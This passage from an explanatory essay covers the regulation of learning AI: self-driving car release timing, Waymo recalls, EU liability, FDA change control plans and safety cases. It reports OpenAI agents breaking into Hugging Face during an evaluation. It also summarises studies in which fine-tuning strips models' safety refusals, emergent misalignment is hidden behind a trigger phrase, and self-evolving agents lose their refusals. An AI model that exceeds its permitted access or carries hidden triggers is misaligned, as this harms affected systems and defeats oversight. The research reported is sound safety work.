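| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The number of lives saved in a year is roughly the number of deaths there would be without self-driving cars, multiplied by the share of miles those cars drive and the fraction by which they reduce the death rate. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer drove 1% of all miles, they would save about 37 lives a year. If cars that were 90% safer drove 80% of the miles, they would save nearly 27,000. Early release therefore saves few lives at first. Its advantage comes from starting adoption sooner and letting the cars learn on real roads. In the early scenario, that learning makes them about 90% safer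 by 2035, five years before the late scenario begins.

Kalra and Groves modeled 500 possible futures for automated vehicles. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. These results are not forecasts, because the model's user must supply the assumptions, including how fast the cars spread and improve, how much people drive, and whether owners can upgrade the cars they have bought (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*).

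Waiting did about as well only when self-driving cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. That looks less implausible now, because Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as already safer than people, even though Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has only a few thousand vehicles. But Waymo's cars learned on public roads, so its experience supports gradual release more than it supports waiting.

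The calculation also depends on how the public reacts to early crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. If a crash in 2021 halted sales until 2040, the early scenario would lose most or all of its advantage, and a distrustful public might then adopt the cars more slowly than in the late scenario. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a pedestrian's death during a 2018 Uber test in Arizona as the kind of event that can slow or stall adoption. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that 60% of motorists are still afraid of self-driving cars. Kalra, whose spouse ran a self-driving company at the time, concluded that the right standard probably lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

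Evidence is still necessary. Even the early scenario assumes that the cars are 10% safer, and RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car met that standard. A company that was wrong about this could release a car more dangerous than the average driver. The calculation is a good argument for a modest safety threshold, but it doesn't establish who must show that a car meets it.

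### Self-certification and recall

American car regulation relies heavily on correction after sale. A manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards and may then sell them without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency can test vehicles, investigate complaints and order recalls. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it within five working days, notify owners and repair the vehicles for free.

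The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights and contain no driving test for software. Some were written for vehicles with a human driver. When Google asked NHTSA how 17 of the standards applied to its driverless car, the agency replied in 2016 that 11 might eventually need new rules, according to a RAND paper. In September 2025 NHTSA announced three rulemakings for 2026 that would adapt its standards on gear controls, windscreen clearing and lighting to vehicles without manual controls. Such changes make these vehicles easier to sell, but they don't require evidence of how well the software drives.

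A Waymo recall shows how the system works when software is at fault. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

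Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee decided on an urgent fix. After testing the fix, Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no car had hit anyone. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished the repair.

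Waymo found the fault and updated every car before anyone was hurt, which seems a strong argument for correction after release. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

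Waymo has also had to address a freeway fault more than once. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures, but on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo imposed new restrictions, updated its software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that in late November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they might enter closed freeway lanes. A second recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway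 Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that 11 entries into closed lanes led to the freeway recall, and that the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final remedy.

These cases show that a company can distribute a software repair quickly without knowing whether the repair has solved the problem. A mechanic can test a replacement brake hose, but engineers who teach a car to recognise construction zones can test it only on zones they have seen, and the next one may have different signs and cones. Correction after release then becomes a series of attempts, and the public is exposed to the failures in between.

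Waymo is also unusually well placed to make corrections because it owns the cars, records what they do and can take them off freeways within a day. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot retrieve the copies, and the maker of a mammogram reader may not learn of a missed cancer for years. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles also intervened, barring Waymo from freeways days before the November recalls and calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department could act quickly because driverless cars need its permission to operate in California, which is a form of control before deployment.

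### European product liability

A recall prevents further harm but doesn't compensate people the product has already harmed. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) will govern compensation for harm from defective products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products.

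Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on a remote server, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must take into account the effects of its ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they released the product, but not if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within their control.

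Victims also get help proving their claims. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer must rebut the presumption. A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. Rules that apply before sale can therefore make liability work better afterwards, which is a reason not to treat the two as alternatives.

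Manufacturers are still not liable if nobody could have found the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defence. The maker of a neural network could argue that nobody had the means to find a particular fault among its weights. If courts often accepted that argument, the people who profit from learned behaviour could often escape liability for it because it is hard to check.

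The directive also leaves out many losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of private data. It would not compensate Matthias's executive, who was delayed by the learning lift, or a company whose software agent paid the wrong supplier.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people and companies bring claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own law.

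### Where liability falls short

A government can also sue on the public's behalf. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). This allegation raises the question Matthias and his critics disagree about, whether a company must have foreseen the particular act or only the danger.

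The suit shows an advantage of liability, which is that it can apply to what a company does at any stage. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so a rule that required evidence only before deployment could have applied too late to prevent it. But the state did not sue until four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years.

Liability deters harm only if the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

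The victim must also prove what caused the harm. This is fairly easy after a taxi crash, because the car has recorded it. It is harder for a woman whose cancer the mammogram software missed, because she may have to show that the radiologist would otherwise have noticed the tumour and that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. Even a victim who wins receives only money, which can pay for a damaged car but cannot reverse a death or the release of an engineered virus.

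Strict liability and compulsory insurance answer part of this criticism. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and compulsory insurance provides money to compensate them. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. The law caps what they owe, however, so victims or taxpayers may bear some of the cost of the worst accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes larger penalties when a company causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe. Courts could then punish companies for taking such risks before a catastrophe leaves no one to sue or no money to pay damages.

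Insurers also need evidence, however. They can price cover for a taxi fleet from its crash records, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI catastrophes have no useful record of similar events, insurers will have as much trouble as regulators estimating the risk. An insurer unwilling to guess would have to refuse cover or ask the developer for tests and analyses before the product went on sale.

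## Approving future changes in advance

Tests that an insurer or a regulator asks for before sale cover only the version tested. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, describe the dilemma this creates for medical AI. A regulator can approve only the version submitted and give up the improvement that learning from new patients might bring. Or it can approve a product that keeps learning, and doctors may soon be using software that the regulator has never examined. Drugs rarely pose this problem because their ingredients stay the same from year to year.

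A regulator can approve a product together with the maker's plan for changing it, which lists the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test each one. If *f* is the approved version and *U* is the procedure by which it learns from new data *D*, the regulator approves *f*, limits what *U* may alter, and sets a test that *U*(*f*, *D*) must pass before anyone uses it. Nobody has to predict what *D* will contain. The maker still has to show that each new version is safe, but it doesn't need a new approval each time.

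American medical device law did not originally allow for approving future changes in advance. It relied on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In December 2022 Congress amended the law so that a maker needs no new application for a change that follows an approved predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

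### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 version had explained these parts in detail. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the product seized.

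The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change with the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The maker of the mammogram reader might list retraining the model on recent images to find more cancers and accepting images from a second make of scanner. The FDA recommends listing a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also say how often it will make them, whether a person or the software itself will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A version tuned to one hospital's patients may work better there, but tuning for each hospital gives the maker many versions to test.

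The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out each change. It first covers where new images will come from, how experts will decide whether each one shows cancer, and how the maker will keep the test images away from the engineers who train the model. It then covers retraining, including what triggers it, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift in the inputs.

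The protocol also sets the tests and their pass marks in advance. The maker compares each new version with both the original product and the last modified version. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The FDA allows a repeat test if the maker finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if, for example, a file was corrupted, but a careless company could abuse the rule by retesting a poor version until it passed by luck.

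Finally, the protocol covers how the update reaches hospitals, what users learn about it, how the maker will monitor the results, and whether the maker can restore the previous version.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others, because two changes that are harmless separately may interact. For example, retraining might improve accuracy on the first scanner by making the model rely on a fine texture that the second scanner's images lack.

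The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). The maker kept each patient's data in only one of the sets for training, tuning and testing. It also checked that the update did not perform worse than the earlier version by more than an agreed margin in any subgroup of patients.

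### Changes that fall outside a plan

A maker cannot use an approved plan to change what its product is for. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for a doctor. Under an approved plan, the maker could extend the software to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker would have to apply again to use images from heat-sensitive cameras, which the plan does not mention, or to offer the software directly to patients, who would have no doctor present to question the result. By the same reasoning, the maker of a mammogram aid could not use a plan to turn it into a replacement for a human reader.

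Even an improvement may fall outside a plan. In another FDA example, intensive care software detects when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining the software, its maker notices that it can also predict instability. The maker cannot add this claim under the plan, because the protocol contains no test of predictions. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the August guidance, stress that a plan covers a change only if the maker carries it out exactly as agreed. For instance, if the maker must use a different method to establish the true diagnoses in its test data, it will probably need a new application even though the plan lists the change.

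Users also need to know that the product may change. The FDA recommends a label stating that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, the label should describe what changed, which data the maker used and how well the device now performs. It should not mention planned changes that the maker has not yet made, because a doctor might rely on a function the device does not yet have.

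Few makers use these plans. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 28% of the plans, the researchers could not find all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. They concluded that some barriers to using the plans must still be unidentified.

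The plans have also not yet brought continuous learning into ordinary medical use. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were locked, and Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues wrote in *AEGIS* (October 2026) that they generally still were. The FDA has said it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers set firm boundaries for them. But experience so far comes from products that change in steps, so it is little evidence of whether a plan could control a system that changes every day.

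### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, so a provider's freedom to update its product depends on which changes count as substantial. Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* page also exempts changes that the provider has "pre-determined" and recorded in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. It gives a new operating system as an example of a change that might otherwise require another assessment.

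The Act deals separately with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose software that reads mammograms learns from biopsy results, and doctors mostly order biopsies for women whose images it has flagged. The new data will include its false alarms but few of the cancers it missed, so retraining may reinforce its mistakes. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that learn in use to remove or reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, and to deal with any loops that remain. The developer of the mammogram software could do this by following up women whose images the software had cleared and adding any later diagnoses to the training data.

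The European exemption for planned changes is less precise than an American plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a maker must give about the changes it expects. This gives makers a strategic choice, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A maker that describes its future changes broadly in the first assessment may need fewer assessments later. But if the description is too broad, the assessor will be approving changes that nobody yet knows how to test.

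Schnurr gives several examples of unclear cases, all involving software that ranks job applicants. An employer might retrain it each year on recent applications, which could slightly change how it treats different groups of people. Or the employer might use the vendor's settings screen to lower the score needed for the shortlist. This would change who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data. Under *Article 96* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

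Makers of medical AI in Europe must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent yet of the American plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of a new assessment often leads makers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would introduce PCCPs, but only for changes that a maker can anticipate when it applies, and makers of innovative products often can't anticipate theirs.

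A planned change to one product can also make another company's product work less well. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another, from a different company, monitors patients afterwards. The monitor sounds an alarm more readily for patients with a high risk score. The first company then recalibrates its program on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and the scores become more accurate. But a given score now corresponds to a slightly different risk, so the monitor may respond too late for some patients. Neither company has necessarily made a substantial modification, and the first company's program could have passed all its tests. Someone would have to test the two programs together to catch the problem.

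### How much evidence one update needs

Each new version needs enough test data to show whether it has become worse. Suppose that the maker of the mammogram reader expects a retrained version to find 80% of cancers and wants to measure this to within 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. For a proportion *p* and a margin of error *m*, the number of cancers needed is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

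With *p* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.03, this comes to 683 cancers. If 6 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, the maker needs about 114,000 screens, more than the roughly 106,000 women in a recent Swedish trial of AI-supported screening.

The number depends heavily on what the maker wants to know.

| Question, answered to within 3 points | Cancers needed | Screens needed |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the new version? | 683 | 114,000 |
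| How sensitive is it in each of four equally large groups of women? | 2,732 | 455,000 |
| How do two versions differ, if each reads different women's images? | 1,366 per version | 228,000 per version |
| How do two versions differ, if both read the same images and disagree on 6% of cancers? | 256 | 43,000 |

The last row shows why it is practical to compare every update with earlier versions. When both versions read the same images, the many cancers that both find or both miss don't affect the comparison, only those that one finds and the other misses. The maker can also use images of known cancers from hospital archives instead of waiting for tens of thousands of new screens. However, archived images may come from older scanners, and they include only cancers that somebody eventually found.

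The maker also can't use the same test images indefinitely. If engineers see a score after every attempt, they gradually learn which adjustments suit those images, and the score rises even if the software is no better with new patients. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. A company that retrained its software every three months and wanted 683 new cancer cases for each test would need 2,732 a year, as many as it would find by screening 455,000 women. Frequent updates may therefore be impossible to check properly, even if each one is small.

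### Bio-creep

Statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new treatment only has to be about as good as the last. The same can happen to software. Suppose a plan lets the maker release any version whose sensitivity is at most 3 percentage points below the previous version's. If ten updates each lose 1 point, each meets the rule, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. Out of 683 cancers, the software would then miss about 205, up from about 137.

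Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by chance. If a test has a 5% probability of passing a version that is too poor to release, and the maker submits 20 such versions over several years, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several rules for approving updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules that did not limit the total number of errors. Two other rules, which limited errors across the whole series of updates, controlled bio-creep while still approving nearly as many useful changes. Such methods generally treat the permitted risk of error as a budget, so a maker that has released many updates cannot keep taking the same risk with each new one.

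A simpler protection is to compare every version with a fixed reference, as Afdideh and colleagues did with software that predicts sepsis. Their original model detected 72.3% of cases. After they retrained it on deliberately contaminated data, it detected 70.2%. A minimum alone would have let this decline pass, because the new version was still above their minimum of 66%. Their procedure sent it for clinical review because it was more than 1.5 points below the original.

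Another version in the same experiment shows the danger of focusing on one measure. It detected 82.4% of cases and was approved, but its specificity had fallen from 93.3% to 85.6%, which more than doubled the share of patients without sepsis who would set off a false alarm. The thresholds were only illustrative, and stricter ones would have ruled this version out. A mammogram reader could fail in the same way if it found a few more cancers but recalled thousands of healthy women.

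The FDA's recommendation to compare each update with the original product should prevent most bio-creep within a single plan. Bio-creep may still occur from one product to the next, because many American devices are cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The law requires a new device to match the earlier one as it was before any changes made under its plan. But once the FDA has cleared a modified version in a later application, other makers may use that version as their reference. Small losses could accumulate over several clearances, although the FDA would have a chance to notice them each time.

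A fixed reference also goes out of date. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods of limiting errors across a series of updates assume that the data never shift. After hospitals replace their scanners, a new version of the mammogram reader might match the original on old images and still miss more cancers in current patients. The maker needs to test on old images to detect a slow decline and on recent ones to measure current performance.

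### Models and agents with many uses

These methods work when the maker knows what a product is for and which measures might get worse. A general-purpose model has so many uses that no short list of measures covers them. Schnurr observes that such systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose, so there is nothing to compare a later version with. An agent with access to a company's files may start doing work that European law treats as high-risk, such as comparing job applicants, though no one deployed it for that purpose.

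Another difficulty is that training a model for one task can alter its behaviour in others. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether further training would undo this. The researchers put 330 harmful requests to models before and after fine-tuning and used another model, GPT-4, to judge the answers. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten examples of compliance with harmful requests, which cost less than $0.20, raised its share of harmful answers from about 2% to nearly 90%. Fine-tuning on harmless data, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers called Alpaca, also raised the share, from under 6% to about 32%. A company that fine-tuned its travel agent on past bookings could therefore weaken the agent's refusals by accident, and tests of booking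 accuracy would not reveal it.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, and neither did a model trained on the same code in conversations where the user requested insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the deception implied by the examples.

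In another version of the experiment, the model gave such answers mainly when the request contained a trigger phrase. A developer that tested it without the phrase would have concluded that the fine-tuning had done no harm.

Later work suggests that the effect is fairly general but developers may be able to detect and repair it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found patterns of activity inside the models that predicted the misalignment. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the misalignment.

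An agent can change even if nobody retrains its model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents that learn from their own experience by updating their models, memories, tools or working procedures. All four kinds of update could lead to harmful behaviour, even in agents built on the best models of the time. In one experiment, a programming agent stored records of its previous work and consulted them in later tasks. It then refused about 54% of harmful programming requests, down from about 99%. Other agents wrote insecure tools and kept using them. Changing the agents' instructions helped somewhat but fell far short of solving the problem.

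These experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and some used training data that no responsible company would choose, so their percentages are a poor guide to the failure rates of current products. But the experiments do undermine the assumption, behind most change plans, that a developer can tell from the nature of a change which tests to repeat. A new make of scanner is unlikely to affect anything except how well the mammogram reader interprets images, but fine-tuning a software agent to write better expense reports might also change how it handles passwords.

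The developer of such an agent could still prepare a change plan, but the plan would have to require repeating a broad set of safety tests after every change to the model, including tests of behaviour that the developer did not mean to alter. The plan could also reduce the damage from an unexpected change by setting limits on the agent's access, which are easier to check than limits on what the model has learned. For instance, it could list the accounts the agent may use and require a new approval before adding another.

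Memory needs different treatment because it accumulates without a new release. An agent that passed its tests with an empty memory may behave differently after six months in an accounts department. The developer could test copies that already contain months of realistic records, repeat the tests after a set amount of use, and be able to restore an earlier version of the memory if the results get worse.

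### Which changes should trigger new evidence

Requiring a full assessment after every change would delay security fixes and discourage improvements. Schnurr summarises a rule of thumb from European product law that a change is substantial if it brings dangers the first risk assessment did not cover, or makes known ones worse, and the product then needs extra protection. Engineers can often tell from the design whether a change to a machine with known parts has raised the risk, but with a learned system they may have to test the new version.

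Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update that did not change the cars' intended use, so a developer cannot judge a change's effects by its purpose. A sensible rule would therefore require some tests after every change to a learned model, however minor it seems, and a new approval for certain changes even if the model passes them.

| Change | Example | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Repair that leaves the model alone | A corrected login page for the mammogram reader | Ordinary software tests |
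| Retraining on the same kind of data for the same use | Recent mammograms from the same scanners | The tests in the plan, against the original and the last version |
| New inputs or surroundings | A second make of scanner; a taxi service in a snowier city | Tests on data from the new setting, and a new approval if the plan does not cover it |
| New or fine-tuned general-purpose model | A replacement for the model inside a software agent | Broad safety tests, including behaviour that the developer did not mean to change |
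| More autonomy or weaker safeguards | An agent that no longer needs approval for payments | A new approval |
| Learning during use | An agent's memory after six months | Repeated tests at agreed intervals |

Changes in autonomy and safeguards are easy to overlook because the model may stay the same. Schnurr lists both among the changes that could affect a system's risk, along with new tools, revised instructions and different human oversight. If a hospital stops having a second radiologist check the software's results, patients depend more on the software even though its maker has not changed it. The hospital should then have to produce evidence for the new arrangement, since the maker may not know about the change.

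Miles driven by earlier versions of a driverless taxi's software may be weaker evidence that a new version is safe. A company could at least test the new version on recorded traffic, including every situation in which an earlier version made a serious mistake.

Evidence can also become outdated when the product stays the same but its surroundings change. Afdideh and colleagues tested a detector that compares incoming patient data with data from the original hospital. It detected the shift every time in batches of at least 500 patients from a different hospital, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the original one. It was less reliable with small batches, so a rural clinic might wait a long time for a warning. The detector also checks only the inputs. If a new treatment changed the early signs of sepsis, the usual measurements could mean something different without looking unusual.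 The maker would discover this only by comparing the software's predictions with patients' later outcomes.

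## Safety cases

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It explains why a product that passes its required tests is safe. A change plan lists the tests that a developer must repeat after an update, but it doesn't require this explanation.

Car regulators have traditionally relied on lists of required tests. A brake test with a fixed speed and a maximum stopping distance gives much the same result whoever runs it, and a small company can read the list and know what it has to do. But whoever writes the list must already know what can go wrong. If a regulator tested a driverless taxi in 200 traffic situations, the developer could train the software until it passed them all, and nobody would know much about how it handled other situations. A regulator that asks for a safety case sets a goal and leaves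 the developer to find the dangers, explain how it has dealt with them and defend the explanation. This is harder for the regulator, which has to judge an argument instead of checking a test result.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended the method to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people and a public inquiry recommended the change. Engineers now also write safety cases for cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

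### Claims, arguments, evidence, scope and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the taxi stops for school buses". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, including test results, driving records, analyses of the design and proofs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. People often skip the argument because the connection looks obvious. For example, a taxi that stopped in all 500 simulated encounters with a school bus will probably stop for real ones only if the simulated buses look and move enough like them, which needs its own evidence.

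The scope of a safety case is the version of the system it covers, and where, when and for what purpose people may use that version. A case for a driverless taxi in dry weather in Phoenix does not cover the same taxi in Boston in January. Scope also helps divide the work. In England, the maker of health software and the hospital that installs it each have to write a clinical safety case. The maker of software that reads mammograms could argue that it is accurate on certain scanners, and the hospital could argue that it has those scanners and that its radiologists have time to check the results.

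A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as a video of the taxi driving past a stopped school bus would. More often, they weaken the evidence for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, the engineers may have tested last month's software or counted a near miss as a success. A careful developer records each defeater beside the claim it threatens and answers it, so that a reviewer can see which doubts were considered and which were missed.

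Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Long cases can be weaker than they look, because the main claim may depend on every claim below it. Suppose a case has 20 such claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 claims are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To be at least 98% sure of them all, whether or not the errors are independent, the developer would have to be 99.9% sure of each.

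### A worked fragment for the driverless taxi

Suppose that a company wants to run driverless taxis in one town. Part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The taxi is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver |
| Scope | One town; roads with limits up to 30 mph; day and night; rain but not snow; software version 8 |
| Claim 1 | Within this scope, the company has reduced every hazard it identified to an acceptable level |
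| Claim 1.1 | The taxi does not pass a school bus that is letting children on or off |
| Claim 1.1.1 | It recognises the bus's stop signals from at least 50 metres away |
| Claim 1.1.2 | Once it has recognised them, it stops and waits until they go off |
| Claim 2 | The taxi stays safe enough if it ends up outside this scope |

The company can derive the 50 metres from the taxi's stopping distance. A car that travels at speed *v*, reacts after time *t* and then slows at rate *a* needs a distance of

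*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, the stopping distance is about 37 metres. Recognising the signals at 50 metres therefore leaves a margin of 13 metres.

For claim 1.1.1, the company could hire a school bus and test the taxi's cameras on a track, in rain and at dusk. It could also record encounters on the road with a safety driver in the car. To be 95% confident that the taxi misses at most one signal in 1,000 encounters, the company needs about 3,000 representative encounters without a miss. At 40 encounters a day, that would take 75 school days. Simulation could add situations that are too rare to wait for, such as a bus half hidden by a lorry. Claim 1.1.2 needs tests of the whole car, because a car that detects the signal may still respond incorrectly.

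The company then looks for defeaters.

| Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| All the recorded buses belong to one operator and have the same lamps | Test with buses from other operators |
| The simulated images are clearer than those from a wet camera | Recreate real encounters in the simulator and compare the results |
| The taxi recognises the bus but gives priority to another goal, such as keeping out of its way | Test complete encounters, including ones where goals conflict |
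| Version 9 predicts other drivers' movements differently | Repeat the encounters before releasing version 9 |

The third and fourth defeaters resemble what happened to Waymo in 2025, when new prediction software interacted badly with a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses. A safety case would have helped only if someone had thought to ask how the two might interact. But it gives engineers a place to record that question, and after an incident it helps them find which claim was false.

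If the company can't answer a defeater, it can narrow the scope, for instance by keeping the taxis off the road during school runs until it has recorded buses from every local operator.

### York's method for autonomous systems

Claim 1 covers only the hazards the company identified, so the company also has to show that it searched thoroughly. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage method for this from the University of York. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a ready-made pattern for that part of the argument. For the taxi, the stages would go roughly as follows.

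1. Operating context. The company defines what the taxi may do by itself, the conditions in which it may do it, and the scenarios it will meet there, such as a junction with broken traffic lights.
2. Hazardous scenarios. Engineers study the taxi's interactions with its surroundings and the decisions it makes, then work out which decisions could hurt someone and when. Pulling away from the kerb is harmless on an empty street but dangerous beside a cyclist.
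3. Safe operating concept. The company specifies how the taxi must behave to keep these hazards acceptable, for instance by leaving a wider gap beside cyclists at higher speeds. It also checks that this behaviour would be enough.
4. Safety requirements. Engineers turn the concept into requirements for parts of the taxi. The sensors might have to locate a cyclist to within 20 centimetres.
5. Design. They justify the design against those requirements, for instance by explaining why the taxi needs both cameras and laser sensors.
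6. Hazardous failures. They look for dangerous failures within the design, such as one blown fuse that disables both kinds of sensor, and find ways to prevent them or limit their effects.
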